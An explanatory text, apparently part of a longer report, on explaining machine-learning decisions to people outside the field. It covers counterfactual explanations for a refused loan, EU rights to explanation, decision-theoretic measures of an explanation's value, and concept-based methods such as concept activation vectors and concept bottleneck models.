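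The interviews are better evidence about people who build models than about anyone else. Seventeen of the 22 interviewees called themselves data scientists or machine-learning engineers, and the researchers found them through acquaintances and referrals. The findings about what doctors and bank staff want are therefore based mostly on what builders think.

*Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) describes a one-day workshop on explaining machine learning to people outside the companies that develop it. The 33 participants came from five countries and included 15 machine learning developers, nine policymakers, six legal experts and three designers. Bhatt and colleagues start from the complaint that developers use explanations to debug their own models, while little of this work reaches users, regulators or the public. One participant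 gave the example of a government official who checks whether farmers comply with the rules. If the official can't override the model's prediction for a particular farmer, the official will come to doubt that the model is useful. The problem in that case is the official's lack of authority, which a clearer explanation wouldn't change.

Participants also thought that people may need explanations only for part of the time they use a model. A doctor might examine the reasons closely at first and rely on them less after learning when the predictions are reliable. This could save a lot of reading, but only if the model stays the same. One participant warned that an update that makes a model more accurate can still make decisions worse if the model no longer behaves as users have learned to expect.

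Both studies predate the widespread use of large language models, so they are a better guide to credit scores and hospital predictions than to chatbots. But some of the problems have lasted. Orgad and colleagues wrote in 2026 that people outside the field often lack the expertise to use interpretability tools and rarely adopt them. One of their examples of success is a 2025 system that combined GPT-4 with explicit rules to extract clinical data in a form that radiologists could audit. They report that this let radiologists use the system confidently while keeping oversight, which is encouraging, although the radiologists' confidence doesn't measure the system's accuracy.

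### Why a job title is not enough

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez et al., 2021) objects to sorting people by role. A doctor and a patient are both "consumers" of a diagnostic model, but they know different things and face different choices. Sorting people from novice to expert has a similar problem, because a patient who knows no statistics may know better than anyone that their symptoms were recorded incorrectly.

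Their alternative is to describe what people know separately from what they need. Knowledge can be formal (the kind found in textbooks), instrumental (practical skill with tools) or personal (gained from experience). Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider setting, such as the bank branch or the history of lending in a neighbourhood. A credit analyst has formal knowledge of lending, and an applicant has personal knowledge of their own finances.

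Suresh and colleagues divide needs into three levels. The top level contains understanding the model and trusting it, which they treat as long-term goals that no explanation achieves directly. The middle level contains seven objectives, such as improving a model, justifying a decision to someone else and contesting a decision. The lowest level contains tasks, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable. The same task can serve several objectives. A doctor might judge a prediction's reliability to decide on a treatment, and a lawyer might do it to challenge the treatment afterwards.

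Suresh and colleagues applied the scheme to 58 papers about interpretability systems or their users. They found people with practical machine-learning skills in 23 of the papers, but people with personal knowledge of the subject, such as patients, in only 12. This suggests that researchers tend to overlook the second group. Coding papers can't show whether a team using the scheme would build better explanations. Most projects don't need the full grid. Its most useful lesson may be that a team should ask what its reader already knows, because an explanation only helps if it adds to that.

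A person's needs also change with what they are doing. *Human-Centered Explainable AI* gives the example of a doctor who wants an overview of a risk model when first learning to use it, and the reasons for one patient's score when treating that patient. "Doctors" is therefore too broad a description of an audience, because even one doctor may need two explanations.

### A refused loan

People affected by a model's decision didn't choose the model, usually can't examine it, and may see only one of its outputs. They can try to get a different decision later, which researchers call recourse, or argue that the present decision is wrong.

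A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Suppose that the bank approves applicants who score at least 80 on this invented formula:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + age − 12 × *p*

Income and debt are in thousands of dollars, and *p* is 1 if the applicant lives in a postcode where many borrowers have defaulted and 0 otherwise. An applicant aged 30 earns $40,000, owes $10,000 and lives in such a postcode. The score is 80 − 30 + 30 − 12 = 68, so the bank refuses the loan.

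To find a counterfactual, a program looks for an altered applicant *x*′ who is as close as possible to the real applicant *x* but would get the loan:

minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′), subject to score(*x*′) ≥ 80

The function *d* measures the size of the change. If it simply counts how many features differ, four answers are equally good, since each alters one feature and adds exactly 12 points:

- owe $4,000 less
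- earn $6,000 more
- live in a different postcode
- be 42 years old

All four statements are true of the model, but two are useless as advice. The applicant won't turn 42 for another twelve years, and moving house to get a loan would be absurd. The usual remedy is to require *x*′ to belong to a set *A* of changes the applicant could make. Age is easy to exclude, but income is harder because a $6,000 raise may be realistic for one person and out of reach for another, and the bank doesn't know which. Offering several options is safer than letting the program pick the "smallest" change.

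Even a feasible suggestion can fail. If the model also gave points for savings, an applicant who used $4,000 of savings to pay off debt might lose as many points as they gained. The bank might also replace the model before the applicant returns. And a higher score doesn't always mean a lower risk. Participants in the workshop that Bhatt and colleagues describe imagined a patient who loses weight because a model linked weight to a poor prognosis. If the patient still has high blood pressure and the model doesn't include it, the new prediction will be too optimistic. The loan model would similarly underestimate the risk of a borrower who moves a debt to a relative, where the bank can't see it.

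The participants also doubted that everyone would benefit equally. They discussed software that screens apartment rental applications, and thought that brokers and well-informed applicants would use its explanations to improve their next attempt while disadvantaged applicants kept being rejected. One participant suggested using simpler models whose explanations people can act on. The worry is plausible, but it came from professionals discussing a scenario. They called for systems to be designed and evaluated with the affected communities.

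An explanation designed for recourse can leave out what an applicant needs to contest a decision. If the bank shows only changes that the applicant could make, it will recommend paying off $4,000 and leave out the postcode. But the postcode lowered this applicant's score by 12 points, the full gap between refusal and approval. An applicant who knew that might complain instead of paying. Suresh and colleagues would add that an explanation of a loan model is incomplete without its social background, such as redlining, which is denying credit to whole neighbourhoods, often on racial lines. Facts that the applicant can't act on may be the best grounds for a challenge, so an applicant who might seek recourse or contest the decision needs both kinds of information.

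### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract. In those cases, the organisation must generally let the person have a human intervene, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

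The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that makes such an assessment must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that would be neither concise nor intelligible. If the company objects that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

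The court said it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the court presented it as one way to meet the requirement. The invented bank would probably fall short if it told the applicant only to reduce the debt, because the applicant would not learn that the bank had used the postcode. The words "actually applied" also seem to require some faithfulness, and the imitation models that Rudin criticises could give the customer reasons that played no part in the decision.

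Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. According to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a system covered by the article. These are most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give the person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right isn't limited to fully automated decisions, so it can apply when a loan officer sees the score and makes the final choice.

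The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. According to a commentary from the research programme AlgoSoc, it will therefore probably remain secondary to the GDPR. Consumer groups hope it will do more. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, which is a stricter standard than being true.

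Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025). A later amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the main obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Those obligations are in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The general starting date remained 2 August 2026, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also notes.

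The Article 86 right to an explanation is weaker than this date suggests, for two reasons. First, the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Second, under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the Chapter III date only if the design changes significantly on or after that date. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline of August 2030. A bank with an existing model could therefore argue that it owes nobody an Article 86 explanation yet. For now, someone refused by a fully automated system probably has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

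### Writing the purpose down

A team can turn all this into one sentence that names the person, the decision, the information the person already has, and the measure of success. For the refused applicant, it might be:

> An applicant has a refusal letter and their own financial records, and is deciding whether to ask the bank to correct its data. They should make the right choice more often with the explanation than with the letter alone.

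Researchers could test this with volunteers and mock refusals. In half the cases, the bank's data would contain an error, such as a $4,000 debt the applicant had already repaid. The researchers would count both missed errors and needless complaints, because someone who always complained would catch every error. The sentence covers only one of the applicant's choices. A team that also wanted to help people reapply would need a second sentence and a second test, since an explanation that did well on the first test might do badly on the second.

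Compare a more familiar kind of aim:

> The explanation should help customers understand and trust the loan model.

The goal of increasing customers' trust doesn't specify which customers, what they are deciding or how anyone would recognise success. More trust would be bad for an applicant whose repaid debt is still in the bank's records.

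## Working out how much an explanation could help

A trial with mock refusals takes time and money, and the team may learn only that the explanation made no difference. This could be because the explanation was poor, because applicants were already choosing well without it, or because the available information did not allow anyone to choose better. In *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025, revised 2026), Guo, Ustun and Hullman offer a way to tell these possibilities apart, partly before any volunteer sees an explanation. They use decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, to measure an explanation's value by how much it improves decisions.

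Hullman argues in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that recent calls for pragmatic and actionable research need this kind of precision. Researchers can pick a concrete task, as those calls advise, and still not know how well anyone could have done at it.

### Writing a task as a decision problem

Guo and colleagues use the example of a doctor who must decide whether a patient should have a biopsy. The scores below are theirs, but the patient numbers are invented. A decision problem has four parts:

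- The actions are to do the biopsy or not to do it.
- The states are the possible facts that the doctor is unsure about, here whether the patient has the disease.
- The utility is a score for each combination of action and state. A biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is not. No biopsy scores 0.5 either way.
- The signals are what the doctor sees before choosing, such as the patient's record, a model's prediction and perhaps an explanation.

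The team also needs data that show how often each signal goes with each state. Suppose that 40% of patients have the disease. A doctor who knows only this has to treat everyone alike. Doing a biopsy on every patient would score 0.4 on average and doing none would score 0.5, so the best expected score with no information about individual cases is

*R*(nothing) = max(0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0, 0.5) = 0.50

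Now suppose that the records, read perfectly, divide the patients into two equal groups, one with a 70% risk of disease and one with a 10% risk. A biopsy is worth doing when the risk is above 50%, so the best policy is to do it for the high-risk group only:

*R*(record) = ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.60

In general, for any signal *V*,

*R*(*V*) = average over *v* of [max over *a* of the expected *u*(*a*, *s*) given *v*]

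where *v* is what the doctor happens to see, *a* is an action, *s* is the state and *u* is the utility. Nobody can do better than 0.60 on average from these records, however clever they are, because the records don't settle who has the disease.

### Why a perfect reasoner gains nothing

Suppose that the doctor also gets an explanation, such as an X-ray with some regions highlighted. A program computes this explanation *z* from the record *x* and the model's prediction *ŷ*:

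*z* = *E*(*x*, *ŷ*)

Anyone who has *x* and *ŷ* could in principle work out *z*, so seeing *z* cannot change the probability of disease:

*p*(disease | *x*, *ŷ*, *z*) = *p*(disease | *x*, *ŷ*)

If the probability stays the same, so does the best action, and so does the average score:

*R*(record, prediction, explanation) = *R*(record, prediction)

Guo and colleagues prove this from a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing a signal or adding noise to it never makes it more useful for any decision. The proof therefore also covers explanations that involve some randomness. The same argument applies to the prediction, because the model computes it from the record. If the doctor can see everything the model uses, a perfect reasoner in the doctor's place would gain nothing from the prediction either.

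This perfect reasoner knows the exact probability of disease for every possible record. No doctor knows that about X-rays, which is one reason a hospital might want a model. A real doctor can miss a sign of disease in an X-ray, or see it and misjudge how much it matters. An explanation of this kind can help only people who, like this doctor, haven't extracted all the information in the record. Anyone who proposes one therefore assumes that its users fall short in some way, and Guo and colleagues want researchers to state how the explanation is supposed to help.

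The doctor might compare the highlighted regions with what they know about the disease, judge how likely the prediction is to be right, and give it more or less weight. Someone who knew nothing about either X-rays or the model could not do this, and would need to be told something about the answer directly, such as the chance that the prediction is correct. (Fok and Weld argue, more strictly, that an explanation has to let people verify the prediction.) The proof does not apply if the model uses information the doctor can't see, such as a blood test, because even a perfect reasoner can then learn something new from the model's prediction and explanation.

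Hullman concludes that the ceiling depends on the task and not on the explanation method, which she admits is surprising at first. In the biopsy example, a better heatmap might bring doctors closer to 0.60, but no heatmap can raise that ceiling. Researchers should therefore examine the task before they compare methods.

### Three values of an explanation

Suppose that doctors who see the record and the prediction, but no explanation, can divide the patients into two equal groups with risks of 60% and 20%. They would get these groups if they put one in six high-risk patients in the low-risk group and one in six low-risk patients in the high-risk group. They biopsy only the 60% group, so they score ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.55. With explanations, they score 0.57. Guo and colleagues define three values, which are shown for these doctors in the table.

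| Value | Formula | Biopsy example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | *R*(record) − *R*(nothing) | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Human-complementary | *R*(decisions, record) − *R*(decisions) | 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05 |
| Behavioural | average score with explanation − average score without | 0.57 − 0.55 = 0.02 |

The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain from information about individual patients. The human-complementary value is the part of this that the doctors' decisions don't already reflect. The behavioural value is how much the explanation actually improved the doctors' decisions, which researchers can find only by experiment. Here the gain was 0.02, which is a fifth of the theoretic value and two fifths of the human-complementary value. It corresponds to a fall in misplaced patients from one in six to one in ten.

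*R*(decisions) is the score of a perfect reasoner who sees only the doctors' decisions and knows how reliable they are. In the example, this equals the doctors' own score because they make the best use of what they know. But suppose very cautious doctors did a biopsy on everyone. They would score 0.40, while a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from their identical decisions and would score 0.50 by doing no biopsies. If an explanation then raised these doctors' score to 0.55, its behavioural value would be 0.15, which is more than the theoretic value of 0.10 because part of the gain would come from dropping a bad policy.

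The behavioural value can also be negative, because people can't always ignore a misleading highlight. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that information never hurts someone who uses it optimally, since they can always ignore it.

A team can work through the values starting with the easiest to estimate. The theoretic value requires only past cases with known outcomes, and if it is small, the team should look for another task. The human-complementary value also requires asking some doctors what they would decide. If that value is small, the doctors already know nearly everything an explanation could show them. An experiment makes sense when both values are reasonably large. If it then shows little gain, the problem may be the explanation or the training people got in using it.

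Hullman adds that researchers can ask participants for probabilities as well as decisions. In the biopsy example, a doctor who estimates 40% for a patient whose probability is 70% hasn't extracted the information from the record. If the doctor says 70% but still doesn't order the biopsy, they have the information but aren't applying it, at least by the study's scoring. These two problems probably need different remedies.

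Guo and colleagues also tried the calculation on real hospital chest X-rays. They used blood tests that indicate heart problems as the state and kept the score of 0.5 for no biopsy. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline. They then asked how well a perfect reasoner could do from an explanation alone, without the X-ray. Explanations that showed a similar past case did better than LIME and SHAP, two common methods that score how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. But all of them fell far short of 0.12, so a doctor would still have to get most of the information from the X-ray. Nobody in the dataset was actually deciding on a biopsy, though, and the researchers inferred the doctors' "decisions" from written radiology reports.

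### Pointing people to what they missed

If the human-complementary value is a valid measure, explanations that target what people are missing should help more than ordinary ones. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 421 online participants who estimated house prices, first alone and then with a model's help. The researchers disguised two useful facts, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" on altered scales. One model used these facts and another, about equally accurate, did not.

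Some participants saw a SHAP table showing how much each feature had raised or lowered the predicted price. Others saw the same table with highlights on the features that let the model add information missing from people's own estimates. With the model that used the disguised facts, people's percentage error fell by 6.94 points when they saw the highlighted table. It fell by 5.88 points with the plain table, which was no better than the 5.96 points with no explanation. With the other model, which had less to add, error fell by only 5.31 points with the highlighted table.

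The improvement from highlighting is about one percentage point, and the researchers arranged the task so that people would be missing something. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept. People in an ordinary workplace may not be missing anything so clear-cut, and someone would first have to collect their unaided decisions to find out what they are missing.

The same researchers applied their calculation to earlier data in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were fake. The model's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information available, and people's unaided decisions contained about 15%. When people could see the predictions, their decisions contained only about 30%. They were losing more than half of the useful information in the predictions, so a good explanation could have helped a lot, although the calculation can't show what it would look like.

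### What a random heatmap was worth

Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), online workers tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each person judged 20 reviews, and 80 people did each version of the task. The model was right 87% of the time, while people without help were right 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing.

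According to the reanalysis, a heatmap that shaded the ten words with the most weight in the model raised the share of correct decisions by 0.10. Showing two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake, raised it by 0.08, and a heatmap that shaded ten random words raised it by 0.07. By this measure, a heatmap with no information about the model's reasons provided about 70% of the real heatmap's benefit.

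This is partly because the gains are measured against label-only support, in which people see the model's answer but no explanation. In Lai and Tan's version, people also were not told how accurate the model was. They were right 61.9% of the time, compared with 69.7% for those who also saw examples and 72.5% for those who also saw the heatmap. But the heatmap had no advantage over showing people the label and a sentence saying that the model was about 87% accurate, with no explanation. People in that group were right 74.6% of the time.

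The likeliest reason is that every one of these additions made people follow the model more often, which was a good policy here because the model was so much better than they were. Lai and Tan report that people followed the model on 78.7% of reviews with the real heatmap and 73.4% with the random one. If people follow a model of this accuracy on a share *t* of reviews, without any ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, the share they get right is

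0.87 × *t* + 0.13 × (1 − *t*)

because rejecting a wrong answer is also correct. For *t* = 0.787 this gives 71%, very close to the 72.5% that people achieved. The real heatmap's lead over the random one also shrinks on inspection. The extra 5.3 points of following would by themselves raise accuracy by about 4 points, which is enough to account for the difference.

People followed the model's answers more often with the real heatmap, which Lai and Tan take as a sign that they got some meaning from the shaded words. That may be right, but it doesn't show that people became better at spotting the model's mistakes. With the real heatmap, people followed correct answers more often than incorrect ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Other groups, who saw the shaded words without the model's answer, did only slightly better than people with no help.

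People in this experiment also followed the model more when the researchers told them, falsely, that it was only 50% accurate. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers added that this meant being right 5 times out of 10. Almost any extra detail seems to have made the model more persuasive. If the model were worse than its users, the same persuasion would lower the score.

So the heatmap's gain of 0.10 is real in this task, but it is weak evidence that the heatmap explained anything. A behavioural value measures how much decisions changed, and a team that wants to know why they changed needs more comparison groups. It is easy to add one group that sees a random explanation and another that sees a plain statement of accuracy.

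The other reanalysis used an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people judged whether reviews were positive or negative. The gains from explanations were near zero. This result is hard to interpret by itself, because people may already do this task so well that they have little room to improve.

### An audit with a simulated auditor

Guo and colleagues also applied the method to mechanistic interpretability. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic comments. An auditor would see a prompt and one model's output, and decide whether to flag that model as toxic. The explanation listed the one to five most important features from a sparse autoencoder, each described in plain words. The explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 0.00 to 0.04.

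A language model, Qwen3-14B, played the human auditor and had also written the descriptions of the features. The result may be informative about automated audits, but it is not evidence about what people can do with such a list. Even the simulated auditor's gain of a few hundredths could plausibly come from a difference in wording rather than from the features, because the instructions in the paper's appendix cast the model as a security analyst only in the version with features.

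The proof also may not cover audits. It assumes that everyone knows which model they are dealing with and is unsure only about the world, but an auditor is unsure about the model. Two models can give the same answer to the same prompt while their internal activations differ, so even a perfect reasoner could learn something from an explanation based on the activations that they couldn't learn from the prompt and the answer. The ceiling for an audit should therefore include whatever could be learned from the model's internals.

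### Limits of the method

The calculation depends on the utility. In the biopsy example, no biopsy scores 0.5 and the theoretic value is 0.10. If no biopsy scored 0.4, the value would be 0.15, and if it scored 0.2, the value would be 0.05. If it scored 0.05 or 0.8, the value would be zero, because the best policy would be to treat every patient the same way regardless of the record. The example also gives skipping the biopsy the same score whether the patient is sick or healthy, which few hospitals would accept. For a loan, the bank and the applicant would score the same decision differently.

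Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation across a range of scoring rules. If one explanation carries at least as much useful information as another under all of them, a team can rank the two without choosing a rule. If the ranking changes from rule to rule, someone has to choose one. Study participants also need to know which rule they will be judged by. Hullman complains that many studies tell people one scoring rule, or none, and then judge them by another. A doctor who thinks that missing a disease is terrible will order more biopsies, and may look irrational to a researcher who scores every biopsy of a healthy patient as a failure.

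Images and text pose a different problem. No two X-rays are identical, so if each one is treated as a separate signal, it has exactly one outcome, and a perfect reasoner would appear never to be wrong. Guo and colleagues avoid this by coarsening the data. They sort similar images into between 10 and 100 groups and check that the estimated score holds up on cases that weren't used to estimate it. A doctor who sees the original X-ray might notice details lost in the grouping, and could then beat the estimated ceiling. The researchers acknowledge this and say that the people in the experiment should see the coarsened version too, but that would mean testing doctors on something they never use at work. A ceiling can also be too low if doctors know things that aren't in the data, such as how ill a patient looks.

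Some benefits of explanations have no obvious score. Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) argue in *Not All Explanations Are Sought* that people want explanations so they can act better, feel better or understand more. A decision score directly measures only the first. Researchers could measure some learning by scoring people's later decisions without the model, though they would have to specify which decisions and how much later. These scores would still leave out the benefit to a patient who wants to understand an illness that nobody can treat.

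Dignity is harder to account for with this method. A reader of Hullman's blog post about the method, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, argued that subjecting someone to a black box is a small failure of respect, which an explanation might partly repair. The reader imagined a loan officer who learns that a model rejected an applicant because being transgender made the applicant's job less secure. The officer might approve the loan on principle, even if that made the decision worse by the bank's measure. Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should allow for cases where the decision problem itself is wrong. But she thought most research on explanations was unclear about its goals even where an ordinary score would be enough.

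## Building an explanation from human concepts and checking it by machine

A team that has found a task where an explanation could help must then decide what the explanation will consist of. The heatmaps in Lai and Tan's experiment shaded single words. Someone checking an email for fraud is more likely to think about whether the sender is rushing them. Shading "today", "final notice" and "suspended" leaves the reader to connect those words to urgency. This is even harder with pictures, because a single pixel can't show a concept such as stripes. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), people really want to know whether a concept such as "glass" or "paper" mattered in a picture classifier's decision, and which mattered more.

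Been Kim, who made the chainsaw comparison, led a well-known attempt to answer such questions. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) makes two further criticisms of saliency maps. To learn how much ears matter to the label "cat", a user has to look through maps of many photographs and form an impression. The user also can't choose which concepts a map picks up.

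The same researchers tested what people learn from saliency maps. They wrote captions on photographs of cabs, cucumbers and zebras, made some of the captions wrong, and trained four networks that could use the picture, the caption or both. Testing the networks on photographs without captions gave a good idea of which one each network relied on. Fifty online workers then studied saliency maps and rated how much the picture and the caption had mattered. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The researchers' own concept scores closely matched the results of the test without captions, but the workers never saw those scores. The experiment is therefore good evidence that saliency maps are hard to read, but it didn't test whether people would do better with concepts.

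### Testing a trained network for a concept

Suppose a network recognises zebras and someone wants to know whether stripes affect how it does so. Kim and colleagues proposed a method, testing with concept activation vectors, that can address this without changing the network. The user collects pictures of the concept, such as striped cloth and walls, and a set of random pictures. In one of the researchers' tests, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough.

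The user then runs both sets through the network and records the activations in one layer. A layer with 500 units gives 500 numbers for each picture, so each picture is a point in a 500-dimensional space. A linear classifier finds a flat boundary that separates the striped points from the random ones as well as possible. The concept activation vector, *v*, is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped side.

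For each zebra photograph *x*, the method calculates how fast the network's score for "zebra" would change if the activations moved slightly in the direction *v*. This is a directional derivative:

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

Here *f*(*x*) is the list of activations, *h* is the part of the network that turns them into a zebra score, and ∇*h* lists how quickly the score changes as each unit's activation increases. If a layer has only two units, with ∇*h* = (0.5, −0.2) and *v* = (0.8, 0.6), then *S* = 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28. Because *S* is positive, making this photograph's activations slightly more "striped" would raise the zebra score.

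The last step is to count. If *S* is positive for 160 of 200 zebra photographs, the concept's score is

160 / 200 = 0.80

The score uses only the sign of *S*, so 0.80 does not mean that stripes provide 80% of the evidence. A network would get 0.80 whether it gained almost nothing from stripes on those 160 photographs or depended on them heavily.

A linear classifier can find a boundary between almost any two sets of pictures, so a user who supplied random photographs as the "concept" would still get a vector and a score, and the score might be high by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore typically repeat the procedure 500 times with new random comparison pictures, then use a *t*-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value they would expect from a meaningless concept. This check removed "dotted", which had scored highly for zebras in one layer. A concept that passes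 has a consistent effect, but the effect may be small. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 across 500 runs, an average of only 0.53 would easily pass.

The repetitions also leave the user's own examples unchanged, so a fault in those examples affects every run. If all the striped examples were animals on grassland, *v* might point partly towards grass. Kim and colleagues learned a vector for "CEO" from photographs and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, presumably because of the suits and ties in the photographs. Ranking unrelated pictures like this is an easy way to check what a vector represents. The choice of comparison pictures also affects what the test measures. In many of the published results, the researchers compared stripes with dots and mesh, which tests the network's response to stripes relative to other textures.

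The researchers also tried the method on a model that grades diabetic eye disease. One kind of aneurysm had a relatively high score for the "mild" grade, although doctors associate it with a more serious grade. The model did often grade mild cases as moderate. The doctor who advised the researchers said she would like to tell the model to give this kind of aneurysm less weight. A concept activation vector can reveal such a problem but does not give the doctor a way to correct it.

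### Building the concepts into the model

A concept bottleneck model gives the user something to correct. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a network into two parts. The concept encoder *g* turns an input *x* into concept values *ĉ*, and the task predictor *f* turns those values into an answer *ŷ*:

*ĉ* = *g*(*x*), *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*)

The answer depends on the picture only through the concept values. Koh and colleagues built such models for two tasks. One graded arthritis in knee X-rays using ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space. The other identified 200 bird species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. Both need training data in which every example has concept labels as well as the right answer, and there are three ways to train them:

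- Independent training teaches *g* to predict the concepts and, separately, teaches *f* to predict the answer from the true concept values.
- Sequential training teaches *g* first and then teaches *f* from the values *g* predicts, including the wrong ones.
- Joint training teaches both at once, by minimising (error in the answer) + λ × (error in the concepts).

With a small λ, a jointly trained model can predict answers more accurately but concepts less accurately. On birds, an ordinary network was wrong 17.5% of the time, the joint model 19.9%, and the other two bottleneck models about 24%. On X-rays, the bottleneck models did slightly better than the ordinary network, probably because the concepts are the signs radiologists use to decide the grade and so leave out little that matters.

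Koh and colleagues also used linear classifiers to try to recover the same concepts from the ordinary network, much as the zebra method does. On the bird images, these classifiers were wrong about 9% of the time, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. A network trained without a concept may have no clean direction for it, which is a reason for caution about concept activation vectors.

Concept intervention works as follows. Suppose a model separates two sparrow species using two of the concepts that Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, gave their participants. With invented weights, the predictor for one species might be

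log-odds = −1 + 2.5 × (striped chest) − 1 × (white throat)

Each concept has the value 1 if the encoder detects it and 0 if it doesn't, and the formula 1 / (1 + *e*^(−log-odds)) converts log-odds to a probability. In one photograph, the encoder detects the white throat but misses the stripes. The log-odds are −1 − 1 = −2, so the probability is 0.12 and the model chooses the other species. A user who sees "striped chest: no" next to an obviously striped bird can change the 0 to 1. The log-odds become −1 + 2.5 − 1 = 0.5 and the probability rises to 0.62, so the model changes its answer.

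Koh and colleagues found large gains from such corrections. On the X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 of a grade. However, a program, rather than a person, made the corrections using the true values in the dataset, which assumes a user who never misjudges a concept. The researchers call the bird results optimistic for this reason, and say that only careful studies with people could show that a radiologist working with the model does better than either alone.

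A later benchmark, *Measuring What Matters* (2026), shows how much accuracy can depend on the assumption. In an artificial task about robots, a bottleneck model without corrections was right 84.5% of the time. Correcting at most one uncertain concept per robot raised this to 91.8% with perfect values and 88.6% with an expert's values, but lowered it to 83.9% with a language model's values. Correcting every uncertain concept with the expert's values gave only 86.0%, so someone who is sometimes wrong may do better to correct less.

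How much corrections help also depends on how the model was trained. The independently trained X-ray model did best when the program replaced all ten concepts with their true values, but slightly worse than the others when the program replaced none. A joint model with a very small λ got slightly worse when it received the true values, because its "bone spur" value no longer quite matched what a radiologist means by a bone spur. A team therefore needs some idea of how often users will correct the model before choosing a training method.

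### Where the concepts come from

Labelling 112 attributes on thousands of photographs is a lot of work, and the labels are often wrong. Koh and colleagues cleaned up their bird labels by majority vote. If more than half the crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings". This removes many mistakes, but it also lets a model do well on "black wings" by recognising crows.

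Researchers have since tried to do without most of this labelling. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 works on bottleneck models, including two from 2020 and 50 from 2025. It separates choosing concepts and their meanings from detecting those concepts in data. A team can work top-down, by naming the concepts and then learning to detect them, or bottom-up, by finding recurring patterns and then naming them.

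*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a common top-down method. A language model proposes a list of concepts for the task, and a program filters the list. CLIP, a vision-language model that represents pictures and phrases as vectors in the same space, then scores how well each phrase matches each picture:

similarity = cosine of the angle between the picture's vector and the phrase's vector

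The developers train a concept layer to reproduce these scores and fit a simple predictor on top. Nobody has to label photographs by hand, but the concept labels are only as reliable as CLIP, which may give "striped chest" a high score because the bird belongs to a species that usually has one. Knab and colleagues point out that this may just replace dependence on human labels with dependence on a suitable pretrained model. This is a bigger problem in specialised fields, where the pretrained model may have learned little about the concepts.

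A team with some labels has other choices. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes an earlier method that uses a small labelled set to convert one layer of an already trained network into a bottleneck. In *Semi-Supervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained models on data of which only 10% had labels. Across four datasets, the models' concept accuracy was on average 2.44% below that of the best fully labelled alternative, and their task accuracy was 3.93% below. This looks like a good trade-off for a hospital that can pay radiologists to label a few hundred scans but not thousands.

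Bottom-up methods start from the network's activations. A program finds patterns in them, for instance by grouping similar patches from many pictures or using a sparse autoencoder, and then a person or a vision-language model names each pattern. The name is a guess about what the examples share, and some patterns may have no name that people would recognise. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports one internal feature that helped explain predictions in 534 of the 1,000 classes in a standard picture dataset. A name that fits such a feature on pictures of birds could easily be wrong on pictures of furniture.

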